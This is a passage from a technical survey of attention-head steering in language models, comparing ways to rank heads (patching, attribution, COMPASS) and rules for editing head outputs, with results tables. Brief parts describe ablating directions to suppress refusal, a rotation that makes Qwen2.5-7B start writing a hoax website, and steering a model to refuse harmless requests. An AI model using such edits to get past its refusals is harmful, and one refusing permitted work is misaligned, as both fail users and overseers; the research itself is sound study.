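GCM starts from pairs of prompts that differ in one place, for example "Respond in prose" and "Respond in verse" before the same question. The model answers both. Call the first prompt and its response $p$ and $r$, and the second $p'$ and $r'$. The software then runs the model on $p$ but replaces the output of one head, $o_i$, with the output $o_i'$ that the head had on $p'$. The head's score is

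$$\mathrm{IE}_i = \log \pi(r' \mid p,\, o_i \leftarrow o_i') - \log \pi(r \mid p,\, o_i \leftarrow o_i')$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to the entire response. A high score means that this one head, when it behaves as if the prompt had asked for verse, makes the verse response more likely relative to the prose one. The formula doesn't subtract the same difference for the unpatched model, but that difference is identical for every head, so the ranking stays the same.

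Patching is slow. With 50 prompt pairs and 1,024 heads it takes at least 51,200 patched runs. *Attribution patching* replaces them with a linear estimate:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_i = \nabla_{o_i} \log \frac{\pi(r' \mid p)}{\pi(r \mid p)} \cdot (o_i' - o_i)$$

The gradient gives the effect of a small change in the head's output, and the second factor is the change that patching would make to that output. The paper prints this second factor with the opposite sign, which would reverse the ranking. Scoring all heads for a pair takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate usually tracks the effect of actual patching well, except in the first and last layers.

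A third variant, the knockout, replaces $o_i$ with zeros instead of $o_i'$. It finds heads that the model needs to distinguish the two responses, and it requires no second prompt.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested these rankings on three tasks with 50 prompt pairs each: making a model refuse harmless requests, making it more critical of a haiku the user loves, and turning prose into verse. The models were Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, OLMo-2-13B and SOLAR-10.7B. A steered response counted as a success only if a judge model, Llama-3.1-70B, gave it the top mark for the trait, relevance and fluency. The judge agreed with one human annotator in 82% to 95% of cases, depending on the question.

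The table gives success rates when the researchers added the difference of means to the chosen heads.

| Model and task | Activation patching | Attribution patching | Knockout | Probe | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, refusal | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Qwen, less sycophancy | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Qwen, verse | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| OLMo, refusal | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
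| OLMo, less sycophancy | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| OLMo, verse | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| SOLAR, refusal | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| SOLAR, less sycophancy | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| SOLAR, verse | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Each figure is an average over 120 combinations of strength and head count, many of which give poor results, so it reflects how widely a ranking works rather than its best result. Some of the combinations steer 100% of the heads, so every ranking selects the same ones, which slightly shrinks the differences between the averages.

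Heads found by patching did better than heads found by the probe in eight of the nine rows. The exception was refusal in OLMo, where the probe's heads did slightly better. For refusal in Qwen, the probe's heads did worse than random ones. The gradient estimate did as well as full patching and takes less compute, so it is the obvious choice.

The advantage depends on the steering rule. When the researchers replaced each head's output with its average on the contrasting prompts, the probe's heads did clearly better in three of nine cases, including verse in Qwen, where they scored 0.45 to 0.20. With ReFT, which trains the edit on examples of the desired responses, a GCM variant was significantly better in only 44% of comparisons with probes and random heads, compared with 94% for the difference of means. For verse in OLMo, random heads reached 0.43 with ReFT, while those chosen by activation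 patching reached 0.33. Similarly, in the LoFiT results described earlier, vectors trained on ITI's heads did almost as well as vectors trained on LoFiT's own. Training seems able to make up for a mediocre choice of heads.

Over all three rules, both forms of patching averaged 0.40, probes 0.34, random heads 0.27 and knockouts 0.26. The paper reports extremely small p-values for patching's advantage over probes, but it treats 3,240 settings as separate observations even though they share models and prompts, so the pattern across tasks is better evidence than the p-values.

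Two further results weaken the case for choosing heads carefully. Steering a random 3% of heads was enough to reach 100% success on the haiku task, so results on that task are weak evidence of which heads matter. On some models and tasks, adding the unscaled difference of means to every head worked as well as steering a few selected heads, although it sometimes made responses less fluent or less relevant.

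The effect on general knowledge was also unexpected given ITI's reasoning. Scores on the MMLU exam fell as steering succeeded, and the GCM variants that found the smallest effective sets of heads tended to lower them most. Steering all heads at low strength lowered scores only slightly, possibly because a few heads must be steered much more strongly to produce the same change in behaviour. Restricting steering to a few heads therefore does not guarantee a smaller side effect.

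### Scoring a head by the tokens it promotes

*COMPASS*, published in October 2026, estimates a head's effect on the output without patching. It applies ITI's fixed shift to mathematics problems. The model is prompted to give only the answer to each problem, and a grader labels that answer right or wrong. *COMPASS* then computes the difference of means in every head from 800 right and 800 wrong answers for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and for the harder MATH problems.

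Per unit of strength, steering head $i$ adds the vector $\delta_i = W_i\,\sigma_i u_i$ to the residual stream. *COMPASS* compares this vector with the first tokens that the model tends to write. Let $p_+$ and $p_-$ be the distributions of the first token in right and wrong answers, and $W_U$ the final matrix that turns the residual stream into vocabulary scores. Then

$$s_i = (p_+ - p_-)^\top\, W_U\, \delta_i$$

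The product $W_U\,\delta_i$ is the change in each token's logit if the added vector reaches the end of the network unaltered. Calculating logit changes this way is called direct logit attribution. The head's score is high if it raises the logits of tokens that tend to begin correct answers and lowers those of tokens that tend to begin wrong ones.

Because the score leaves out how later layers change $\delta_i$, it can't fairly compare heads at different depths. *COMPASS* therefore adds up the positive scores in each layer. The sums are close to zero for the first two thirds of the network and rise sharply over the last few layers. The method steers the eight best heads within a band of layers at the end of the network. On the 300 problems set aside for tuning, the best band was the last layer alone in Llama-3.1-8B and the last two layers in Qwen3-4B. The method could easily miss a head in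 the middle of the network that works through later layers.

Every case in the main comparison uses eight heads and the same kind of direction. SVAMP is a set of one-step arithmetic problems, and MATH-500 is a 500-problem test set. All figures are accuracy in percent.

| Model | Test | No steering | Probe-selected heads | COMPASS heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 66.8 | 73.8 | 83.7 |
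| | SVAMP | 81.0 | 68.7 | 85.7 |
| | MATH-500 | 42.4 | 23.6 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 76.2 | 71.9 | 89.8 |
| | SVAMP | 81.0 | 44.3 | 90.7 |
| | MATH-500 | 55.2 | 30.6 | 77.8 |
| Gemma4-12B | GSM8K | 49.4 | 22.3 | 88.0 |
| | SVAMP | 74.7 | 64.0 | 79.3 |
| | MATH-500 | 68.4 | 30.3 | 79.8 |

The abstract gives an average gain of 16 points on GSM8K, but the three gains in the table average 23 (16.9, 13.6 and 38.6). Steering with the same heads and strengths chosen on GSM8K also raised accuracy on GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems, from 60.4% to 71.1% in Llama and from 65.6% to 80.4% in Qwen.

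Steering probe-selected heads lowered accuracy in eight of nine cases. This is the most striking evidence against choosing heads by readability, but the researchers tried only strengths from 8 to 32 for these heads. They reported the best result, so in those eight cases every strength they tried lowered accuracy. The results show that steering these heads strongly does harm, but the effect of weaker steering remains untested.

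The "correctness" direction may largely be a switch from stating a result to deriving it. Right answers often began with "To", as in "To find the total", while wrong ones often began with a dollar sign. With steering, the model starts to work the problem out, and Llama's GSM8K answers grew from 93 to 143 tokens on average. Just asking for step-by-step reasoning gave 83.4% on GSM8K in Llama, 92.3% in Qwen and 96.1% in Gemma. Steering roughly matched the prompt in Llama and fell short of it in the other two, though with shorter answers.

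*COMPASS* has more thorough controls than most papers on steering heads. The unsteered baselines for these controls are 1.4 to 1.8 points below those in the main table, for reasons the paper doesn't give, so each control should be compared with its own baseline.

On MATH-500, Llama scored 40.8% without steering and 45.0% with the chosen heads and direction. Steering eight random heads from the same band along their own correctness directions gave 41.1%, and steering the chosen heads along random directions of the same length gave 39.7%. The 4.2-point gain thus depends on both the heads and the direction, although it amounts to only 21 of the 500 problems.

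Reversing the direction had a much larger effect. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 82.9% to 46.8%, against 65.0% without steering, and Qwen's on MATH-500 dropped from 77.6% to 28.0%, against 53.8%. When the researchers steered fewer heads in Llama, GSM8K accuracy declined gradually:

| Heads steered (K) | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K accuracy (%) | 83.7 | 81.9 | 80.4 | 75.1 | 65.0 |

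A single head accounts for more than half of the gain.

Direct logit attribution also worked well for a different task in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), which used it to choose heads for resolving conflicts between instructions of different rank. Steering a random half of all heads worked substantially worse in every setting and made the output collapse about 17 times as often. Steering the heads that the score had rejected was worse still, and in some settings worse than not steering. Direct logit attribution performed about as well as a gradient-based score that takes more compute and follows each head's effect through later layers, so leaving out those layers did no harm in this task.

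### A head's share of the layer's trait vector

Izawa and colleagues use a score that needs neither patching nor output tokens. Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference of means in head $i$, taken between responses with and without a trait. The heads of one layer together write the trait vector $\sum_j W_j \Delta_j$ into the residual stream, and the score of a head is the dot product of its own part with the whole:

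$$s_i = (W_i \Delta_i) \cdot \sum_{j=1}^{H} W_j \Delta_j$$

These scores, added over all heads in the layer, equal the squared length of the trait vector, so dividing each score by that squared length gives the head's share. A head has a negative share if its contribution points against the trait vector.

The score shows which heads write the trait vector in a given layer, but not whether that layer affects the trait. Izawa and colleagues therefore first steered the attention output of each layer separately to find where steering changed the trait. Within the layer they chose, they steered heads one at a time, and heads with higher scores tended to have stronger effects. Switching off the top heads in responsive layers sharply reduced the trait, whereas switching off random heads did not. High-scoring heads in unresponsive layers made almost no difference, so the score is useful only after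 steering has shown that the layer affects the trait.

### Heads that are necessary but not sufficient

Patching heads one at a time can't show how they behave as a group. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, from November 2026, tested groups of heads in three models that answer questions about images, such as whether a dog is to the left or right of a table.

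The researchers paired each image with a copy in which the two objects swap places, so that the correct answer flips. Let $D$ be the score of the correct answer for the first image minus the score of its opposite. They ran the model on the second image, inserted one head's output from the first, and computed

$$\mathrm{recovery}_i = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{second}}}{D_{\text{first}} - D_{\text{second}}}$$

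A recovery of 0 means the head had no effect, and 1 means it restored the first answer completely. The test included only pairs in which the model answered correctly for both images, since otherwise there is no correct behaviour to restore. Each image also served in both roles, so a head that merely favours the word "left" would not rank highly.

Patching any single head in the image encoder produced no meaningful recovery, but patching the encoder's entire output restored the answer almost perfectly, with a recovery of 0.98 to 1.0. The information was spread over too many heads for single-head patching to detect. In the language part of the model, however, a few heads in the middle and late layers stood out.

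The researchers then tested the top $k$ language heads as a group. They "ablated" heads by replacing their outputs with their average over the dataset, which removes what is specific to an image but keeps the outputs in a normal range. With $m(H)$ for the average of $D$ when only the heads in $H$ work normally, and $M$ for all heads, the faithfulness of $H$ is

$$F(H) = \frac{m(H) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

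They ablated only the top heads to test whether those heads are necessary, in which case $F$ falls towards 0. They also ablated everything except the top heads to test whether those heads are sufficient, in which case $F$ stays near 1. The table shows the median number of heads, over twelve datasets, that they had to ablate to remove at least 90% of the effect.

| Model | Language heads | Top heads by recovery | Heads in random order |
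|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 272 | 1 (0.4%) | 91 (33.5%) |
| Ministral3-3B | 832 | 7 (0.8%) | 208 (25%) |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 1,152 | 12 (1.0%) | 576 (50%) |

Removing at most 1% of the heads therefore destroys the model's ability to tell left from right, and the comparison with random-order removal shows that this is not just damage from ablation. But no small group of heads was sufficient for the ability, since faithfulness rose above 0.5 only when 71% to 100% of the heads were left intact.

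These results justify steering the top heads, because the answer depends on them and the remaining heads do not compensate for their loss, but they don't show that the top heads are the circuit that works out where objects are. Small groups may fail partly because ablating hundreds of heads probably also disrupts reading the question and producing any answer. Still, these tests can hardly distinguish heads that compute a result from heads that only pass it on.

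A head can also be necessary for a behavior without being easy to steer. In GCM, ranking heads by knockouts did no better than choosing them at random when averaged over the three steering rules. With the difference of means, it did somewhat better than ranking by probes, averaging 0.41 against 0.37 over the nine cases in the earlier table. Knockouts in GCM replaced a head's output with zeros instead of an average, which can push a model into states it never normally reaches, so the two kinds of knockout are not directly comparable. The image experiments ranked heads by patching and used ablation only to decide how many to steer. With the projective rule, steering those heads raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 7.9 points, while steering the same number of random heads changed it by between −0.4 and 0.1 points.

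### A procedure and its controls

The experiments support attribution patching as the default way to rank heads. It takes little more compute than probing, covers whole responses, and did as well as full patching in GCM.

1. Divide the labelled data into one part for finding directions and ranking heads, one for tuning, and one for the final test.
2. Score every head by attribution patching, using prompt pairs that differ only in the trait. If the first token of the answer largely decides the outcome, direct logit attribution in the last layers is a cheaper alternative.
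3. Patch the leading candidates properly, together with heads in the first and last layers, where the gradient estimate is least reliable.
4. Steer each remaining candidate alone at a low strength and check that the trait moves the right way, since some heads have inverted directions.
5. Choose the number of heads and the strength on the tuning data, then run the final test once.

The most important control is to steer the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers, repeated over several random draws. If the random heads came from the whole network, a difference in results could be due to the choice of layers rather than the choice of heads. The total length of the added vectors should also match, because the same $\alpha$ can add much longer vectors to one set of heads than to another. *COMPASS* equalises $\alpha \sum_i \lVert \delta_i \rVert$ when it compares bands of layers,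 and the same correction would make comparisons between sets of heads fairer.

Steering the chosen heads along random or reversed directions tests the direction in the same way. A reversed direction should push the behaviour below its unsteered level. The puzzle-solving model described earlier did not show this pattern. Nwadike and colleagues also found that the heads that best separated right from wrong attempts in that model had no consistent advantage over random heads. Since no direction helped reliably, this result is weak evidence about how to choose heads.

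Probe-selected heads also belong in the comparison, with their strength tuned separately over a range that starts near zero. Steering every head weakly belongs there too, because it may work for simple traits without any head selection.

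## Rules for changing a head's output

After choosing heads and directions, an experimenter needs a rule for changing each head's output. ITI adds the same vector every time. Other rules depend on the head's output, so the change can differ between tokens in size and sign.

Papers on these rules often write $h$ for the activation and $v$ for the unit target direction, instead of the $o$ and $u$ used above. The projection is then $\rho = v \cdot h$, and any head output is the sum of $\rho v$ and a remainder perpendicular to $v$. Most rules change only $\rho$, so one can compare them by the new projection $\rho'$ each produces.

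### Adding, removing and overwriting

In this notation, ITI's fixed shift is

$$h' = h + \alpha\sigma v, \qquad \rho' = \rho + \alpha\sigma$$

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues instead add $\alpha$ times the raw difference between the two class means, so $\alpha = 1$ shifts the head's output by the distance between those means rather than by one standard deviation.

The opposite operation deletes whatever the activation has along the direction:

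$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v, \qquad \rho' = 0$$

Researchers call this directional ablation and have used it mainly on whole layers, for example to suppress refusal. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) object that it can only remove a feature entirely and that it fails when a negative projection has its own meaning. Subtracting only a fraction of the component would solve the first problem. The second is more serious, because the formula treats a projection of zero as neutral, but a head's average projection can be far from zero.

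Overwriting discards the head's output altogether and substitutes its average over prompts that show the trait, scaled by the strength:

$$h' = \alpha\,\mu_+$$

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested this on heads, with a separate average for each token position. The trained edit in ReFT (representation fine-tuning), which they also tested, has the form

$$h' = h + R^\top(Ah + b - Rh)$$

The rows of $R$ are a few orthonormal vectors. ReFT replaces the coordinates of the head's output $h$ along these vectors, $Rh$, with $Ah + b$, where $R$, $A$ and $b$ are learned. If $R$ has a single row $v$, the new projection onto $v$ is a weighted sum of the entries of $h$ plus a constant. Fixed shifts and directional ablation are special cases in which the experimenter chooses the weights instead of learning them.

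The table compares the three rules on heads that activation patching selected, with success rates averaged as before.

| Model and task | Adding the difference of means | Overwriting with the mean | ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, refusal | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Qwen, less sycophancy | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Qwen, verse | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| OLMo, refusal | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

Overwriting does well considering that it erases everything the head has computed about the question, presumably because other heads supply enough of that information. ReFT's low scores are harder to interpret because the same strengths, 1 to 10, produced changes of different sizes under different rules. The researchers scaled vectors to length one only for ReFT, since doing so helped ReFT and hurt the other two rules.

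### Moving only what falls below a boundary

The rules so far change every output, including those that already show the trait. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* introduces two rules that leave such outputs unchanged. Both start from a linear classifier with weights $w$ and constant $b$, and take $v = w/\lVert w \rVert$ as the direction. The classifier's decision boundary is where the projection $\rho$ equals $m = -b/\lVert w \rVert$. If $\rho \ge m$, the rules don't change the output.

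Below the boundary, target projection moves every activation to the same place:

$$\rho' = s, \qquad s = \mu_+ + \alpha\sigma_+$$

Here $\mu_+$ and $\sigma_+$ are the average and standard deviation of the projections of examples with the trait, so $\alpha$ sets how far beyond their average the activation lands. Mirror projection reflects the activation across the boundary instead:

$$\rho' = \rho + 2\alpha(m - \rho)$$

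At $\alpha = 1$ the reflection is complete, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ the activation stops at the boundary.

The two rules differ most for activations just below $m$. Target projection moves them all the way to $s$ but leaves nearly identical activations just above $m$ unchanged. Mirror projection hardly moves them and makes its largest changes to activations far below $m$.

The paper applied both rules to whole layers of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B, where they restored much of the honesty that a malicious system prompt had removed. The formulas apply equally well to a head's output, but the boundary would probably be less reliable there. The whole-layer activations formed well-separated groups, whereas true and false answers overlapped heavily in LLaMA-7B's best head. A boundary in that head would leave some false answers untouched and move some true ones.

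Even a good boundary between honest and dishonest text may not suit text that is neither. In Llama, activations on neutral prompts fell near or below the honesty boundary, so target projection altered many of them too.

### Projective steering

*Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* proposes a rule for heads that depends on the input without using a threshold:

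$$h' = h + \alpha\,\langle h - \mu,\, v\rangle\, v$$

The angle brackets denote the dot product, and $\mu$ is the head's average output over the training examples. With $\bar\rho = v \cdot \mu$ for the average projection, the rule becomes

$$\rho' - \bar\rho = (1 + \alpha)(\rho - \bar\rho)$$

so it multiplies the head's own deviation from average by $1 + \alpha$. An output exactly at the average doesn't move. Outputs on either side of it move further out, in opposite directions.

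The formula has three consequences. The head's average output over the training examples stays the same because the upward and downward changes cancel. Replacing $v$ with $-v$ has no effect because the two minus signs cancel, so it doesn't matter which end of the direction stands for which answer. Setting $\alpha = -1$ gives every output the average projection, which removes the distinction between the answers without assuming that zero is neutral.

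### Rotation

A fixed shift changes an activation's length as well as its direction. Rotation changes only the direction. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, write one version as

$$h' = r\left(\gamma\, v + \sqrt{1 - \gamma^2}\; w\right)$$

where $r$ is the length of $h$, $w$ is now the unit vector along the part of $h$ at right angles to $v$, and $\gamma$ is the desired cosine of the angle between $h'$ and $v$. Another version turns each activation toward $v$ by a fixed angle. *Spherical Steering*, a method that *Steering Geometry* (2026) describes, adds a threshold and rotates an activation only when it sufficiently favours the opposite of the trait.

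Vu and Nguyen rotate within a fixed plane, spanned by the target direction and a second direction. If $b_1$ and $b_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors in that plane, the part of $h$ inside it is $Ph = (b_1b_1^\top + b_2b_2^\top)h$, in the notation of *Selective Steering* (2026). Rotation to an angle $\theta$ keeps the length of that part and replaces its direction:

$$h' = h - Ph + \lVert Ph \rVert\,(\cos\theta\; b_1 + \sin\theta\; b_2)$$

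The angle can take any value from 0° to 360°. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B was asked to create a hoax website. It refused at 20°, described a fictional one at 100°, began writing one at 200° and offered a responsible alternative at 300°.

The argument for rotation comes from the design of whole layers. Current models normalise the residual stream before each attention and MLP part, which discards its overall length. Vu and Nguyen show that adding a vector just before this step acts as a rotation of less than 180°, and that directional ablation acts as a rotation to exactly 90°. The argument does not apply to individual heads, because the standard design has no normalisation between a head's output and the output projection, so a head output twice as long adds twice as much to the residual stream. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated whole-layer activations in the residual stream, and Vu and Nguyen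 rotated them just after the normalisation steps.

Keeping the length fixed is not always best, even when steering whole layers. Aparin and Gaintseva trained probes on activations from seven models and found that they could detect a concept almost as well from activations scaled to length one as from the originals, but hardly at all from length alone. Yet when they rotated activations strongly, to a cosine of 0.7, the models predicted ordinary text better if they also lengthened the activations by 20%. They suggest that a strong rotation at fixed length leaves less room for everything else the activation represents.

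### One example through every rule

Suppose a head's output has two numbers and the target direction is $v = (1, 0)$, so the projection is the first number. The average output is $\mu = (2, 0)$, the standard deviation along $v$ is $\sigma = 0.5$, and the average over examples with the trait is $(2.3, 0)$. The boundary is $m = 2$ and the target is $s = 4$. One input gives $(3, 1)$, which leans toward the trait, and another gives $(1, 1)$, which leans away from it.

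| Rule | From (3, 1) | From (1, 1) | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shift, $\alpha = 4$ | (5, 1) | (3, 1) | Heads and whole layers |
| Overwriting with the trait's mean, $\alpha = 1$ | (2.3, 0) | (2.3, 0) | Heads |
| Removing the component | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | Whole layers |
| Target projection | (3, 1) | (4, 1) | Whole layers |
| Mirror projection, $\alpha = 1$ | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | Whole layers |
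| Projective steering, $\alpha = 2.75$ | (5.75, 1) | (−1.75, 1) | Heads |
| Rotation to a cosine of 0.96 | (3.04, 0.89) | (1.36, 0.40) | Whole layers |

The fixed shift adds $4 \times 0.5 = 2$ to both projections, so they stay 2 apart. Projective steering adds $2.75 \times 1$ to the first and $2.75 \times (-1)$ to the second, which widens the gap from 2 to 7.5. Target projection reverses their order, so the input that leaned away from the trait ends up further toward it than the other. The full mirror makes the two outputs equal only because they started at equal distances from the boundary.

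Removing the component sets both projections to 0. That is four standard deviations below the average and much lower than the projection of a typical example without the trait, so in this head "removal" would push strongly against the trait.

Rotating $(1, 1)$ raises the first number only from 1 to 1.36, and could never raise it above 1.41, the vector's length. It also shrinks the second number to 0.40, which illustrates the loss of room that Aparin and Gaintseva suspect. Reaching the same angle by addition would move the output to about $(3.43, 1)$, which leaves the second number unchanged but makes the vector two and a half times as long.

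### Sharpening a judgement or imposing a trait

Projective steering pushes a head's output further toward whichever side of the target direction $v$ it is already on. If a malicious prompt shifts the output toward deception, the rule shifts it further that way. The formula is the same for $v$ and $-v$, so an experimenter can use it to sharpen a distinction the head already makes, but not to choose the side or impose a trait.

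Amplifying a head's deviation suits questions such as whether a dog is to the left or right of a table, where the correct side changes from image to image. If the relevant head's output points toward the correct side but is too weak to overcome a bias toward "left" elsewhere in the model, amplifying the deviation can correct the answer. A fixed shift toward "left" would help with some images and hurt with others.

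When steering for honesty, the experimenter always wants the honest side. A fixed shift, overwriting and the two boundary rules all specify that side, so they can move a model that leans toward dishonesty.

The average $\mu$ also has to come from balanced data. If nine in ten training images had the answer "left", $\mu$ would lie close to the typical "left" output, and the rule would push many ordinary "left" outputs toward "right". The projective steering experiments used equal numbers of each answer.

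### Results on three vision-language models

The experiments covered left/right, above/below and in front/behind relations in drawings of flat shapes, computer-generated 3D scenes and photographs. The researchers calculated $\mu$ and $v$ on half of the image pairs and tested on the other half, repeating this for five random splits. They steered every token position, using separate values of $\mu$ and $v$ for image and text tokens.

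The table gives changes in F1 in percentage points. F1 here is an average over the two possible answers, and it falls when a model gives one of them too often. *AdaptVis*, a rival method, changes how all the heads distribute their attention over the image.

| Model | Heads steered | Unsteered F1 | Fixed shift | AdaptVis | Projective steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 1 | 57.9 | −0.4 | +6.7 | +7.2 |
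| Ministral3-3B | 7 | 83.8 | −0.2 | +0.5 | +6.3 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 12 | 94.8 | −0.2 | +0.3 | +2.0 |

In Gemma, AdaptVis comes close to projective steering on F1 but raises accuracy by only 4.1 points, compared with 7.9 for projective steering. Part of AdaptVis's F1 gain comes from spreading answers more evenly between the two options without getting more of them right.

The averages combine very different results across tests. Ministral gained 24.0 points on the front and behind test in photographs but lost 2.3 on the above and below test in 3D scenes. InternVL already answered every question correctly on all but two tests, so nearly all of its gain came from those two.

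Gemma's accuracy on front and behind was about 50%, which is chance, and projective steering did not change it. The researchers suggest that the steered head had no clear tendency on these images, so there was little deviation to amplify. The formula predicts this, although they didn't measure the deviations to confirm it.

They also tested general yes/no questions about images, excluding any about spatial relations. On three such tests, the average change in F1 ranged from −0.3 to +0.1 points in Gemma, from −1.7 to −0.4 in InternVL, and from −1.9 to −0.9 in Ministral. The largest single loss was 4.4 points, in InternVL. The abstract describes general performance as undegraded, which fits Gemma better than the other two. InternVL's average loss on GQA, one of the general tests, was nearly as large as its average gain on spatial questions.

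### How fair the comparison with a fixed shift is

The fixed shift in these experiments follows *Attention in Space*, where Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied ITI's formula to heads involved in spatial reasoning. They used $\alpha = 0.1$ for all datasets and noted that tuning might improve the results. On four outside tests of 200 questions each, accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.3 points, or at most two or three questions per test.

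The comparison with projective steering also used a strength of 0.1 for every model, which is very weak by ITI's standards. If the direction has length one, this strength moves a head by 0.1 standard deviations, whereas ITI's preferred setting for LLaMA-7B moves it by 15. Projective steering at its chosen strength of 2.75 moves a head that is one standard deviation from its average by another 2.75 standard deviations. A shift of 0.1 could hardly have had much effect, good or bad, so its harmlessness on general questions means little.

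The researchers did look for a better value. They tried strengths from 0 to 8 in steps of 0.25 on the training images, and kept 0.1 because every higher value did considerable harm in some of the tests. In three cases where stronger shifts had helped, they chose the best strength for that model and dataset and measured accuracy on the test images:

| Model and photographs | Fixed shift, individually tuned | Projective steering, $\alpha = 2.75$ |
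|---|---|---|
| Gemma, left and right | +2.0 | +3.4 |
| Gemma, above and below | +3.1 | +8.3 |
| Ministral, front and behind | +2.5 | +20.2 |

Projective steering did better in all three comparisons, even though it also used one strength for every model and dataset. Testing the fixed shift only at a strength of 0.1 therefore made it look less useful than it is, but doesn't explain the gap between the two methods.

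The choice of direction is a bigger problem. Projective steering used the difference between "left" and "right" outputs, while the fixed shift used the difference between outputs on correctly and incorrectly answered questions, as Ma and colleagues had done. The fixed shift's direction can't be calculated if the model makes no mistakes, so the researchers couldn't run it on six of InternVL's eight tests or three of Ministral's. If the model makes only a few mistakes, the direction is calculated from only a few examples of them. The search also covered only positive strengths, so it could not have detected an inverted direction of the kind Torop and colleagues found. In Gemma, where the method steers a single head, a wrong sign would reverse the entire intervention.

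The comparison did not include a fixed shift along the left–right direction itself, with its sign and size tuned. Such a shift might work better than expected, because on several tests Gemma gave almost the same answer to every question. A constant push toward the neglected answer could correct that bias, provided the model still encoded the positions of the objects. The experiments show that projective steering works on these tasks and beats one version of the fixed shift, but without this baseline they can't separate the effect of the rule from that of the direction.

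### Which rules can become part of the weights

A fixed shift can be stored in the bias of the output projection, as Li and colleagues did with ITI. Some input-dependent rules can also be stored, if one changes the projection matrix as well. The condition is that the rule is affine, which means that it multiplies the head's output by a constant matrix and adds a constant vector:

$$h' = Mh + c \quad\Longrightarrow\quad W_i h' = (W_i M)\,h + W_i c$$

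One replaces the head's slice $W_i$ with $W_i M$ and adds $W_i c$ to the layer's bias. For projective steering, $M = I + \alpha vv^\top$ and $c = -\alpha(v \cdot \mu)v$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, so the new slice is

$$W_i' = W_i + \alpha\,(W_i v)\,v^\top$$

In the worked example, the rule multiplies the first number by 3.75 and subtracts 5.5, which gives 5.75 and −1.75 as before. Directional ablation sets $M = I - vv^\top$ and adds no vector. Overwriting sets $M = 0$ and $c = \alpha\mu_+$. ReFT is also affine because training fixes its matrices before the model runs.

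A rule can be stored in the weights only if it is the same for every token, because all tokens pass through the same matrix. Projective steering as tested can't be stored this way, since it uses different values of $\mu$ and $v$ for image and text tokens. It could be stored in a text-only model, or if all tokens shared one set of values. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues' overwriting can't be stored either, because it uses a different average for each token position. In models with gated attention, the stored rule acts after the gate, so the experimenter has to calculate $\mu$ and $v$ from gated outputs.

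The boundary rules are not affine, because they treat outputs on the two sides of $m$ differently. Dropping the threshold would make them so, but the model would then also move outputs that needed no correction. Target projection, for example, would take $(3, 1)$ to $(4, 1)$. Mirror projection with its threshold can at least be written compactly as

$$h' = h + 2\alpha\,\max(0,\, m - v \cdot h)\,v$$

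which is the kind of calculation that a single unit in a small neural network performs. It needs an extra component in the model, however, and no choice of $W_i$ and bias can reproduce it.

The rotations described above are not affine either, because they depend on the length of the activation or of its part inside the plane. The exception is rotating every activation by the same angle in the same plane. This is an ordinary matrix multiplication, but it rotates activations that already point toward the trait past the trait's direction.

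Rules that can't be stored still take little computation. Mirror projection on a head with 128 numbers needs one dot product and one scaled addition per token, or about 256 multiplications. The head's slice of the output projection in LLaMA-7B takes more than half a million. The disadvantage of these rules is that the steering code has to run wherever the model does.

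## Setting the strength and the number of heads

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* uses $\alpha = 4$ for one steering rule and $\alpha = 36$ for another, although both promote honesty in the same layer of the same model. The units of $\alpha$ differ between the two rules, so the second push is not necessarily nine times as strong. Units can also differ between papers, which makes their values of $\alpha$ hard to compare. Even when the units match, $\alpha$ describes the push on one head, and the effect on the model also depends on the number of steered heads, $K$.

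### What one unit of α means

In ITI, $\alpha$ is measured in standard deviations of a head's projections. In the difference-of-means experiments by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, it is measured in class gaps, where one gap is the distance between the average with the trait and the average without it. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a vector of length one by $\alpha$, so its $\alpha$ is a raw length. A raw length of 4 equals 20 standard deviations where $\sigma = 0.2$ and 2 where $\sigma = 2$. In projective steering, $\alpha$ multiplies the head's own deviation from its average.

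To convert standard deviations into gaps, let $g$ be the gap and $s$ the standard deviation within each class. ITI calculates $\sigma$ from true and false examples together, so with equal numbers of each,

$$\sigma^2 = s^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}g^2$$

The gap between the class averages can therefore never exceed $2\sigma$, so ITI's $\alpha = 15$ shifts a head's output by at least 7.5 times the gap. If the gap is $\sigma$, which for bell-shaped classes means a probe accuracy of about 72%, the shift is 15 times the gap. An output typical of a false answer then lands 14 gaps beyond the average for true answers.

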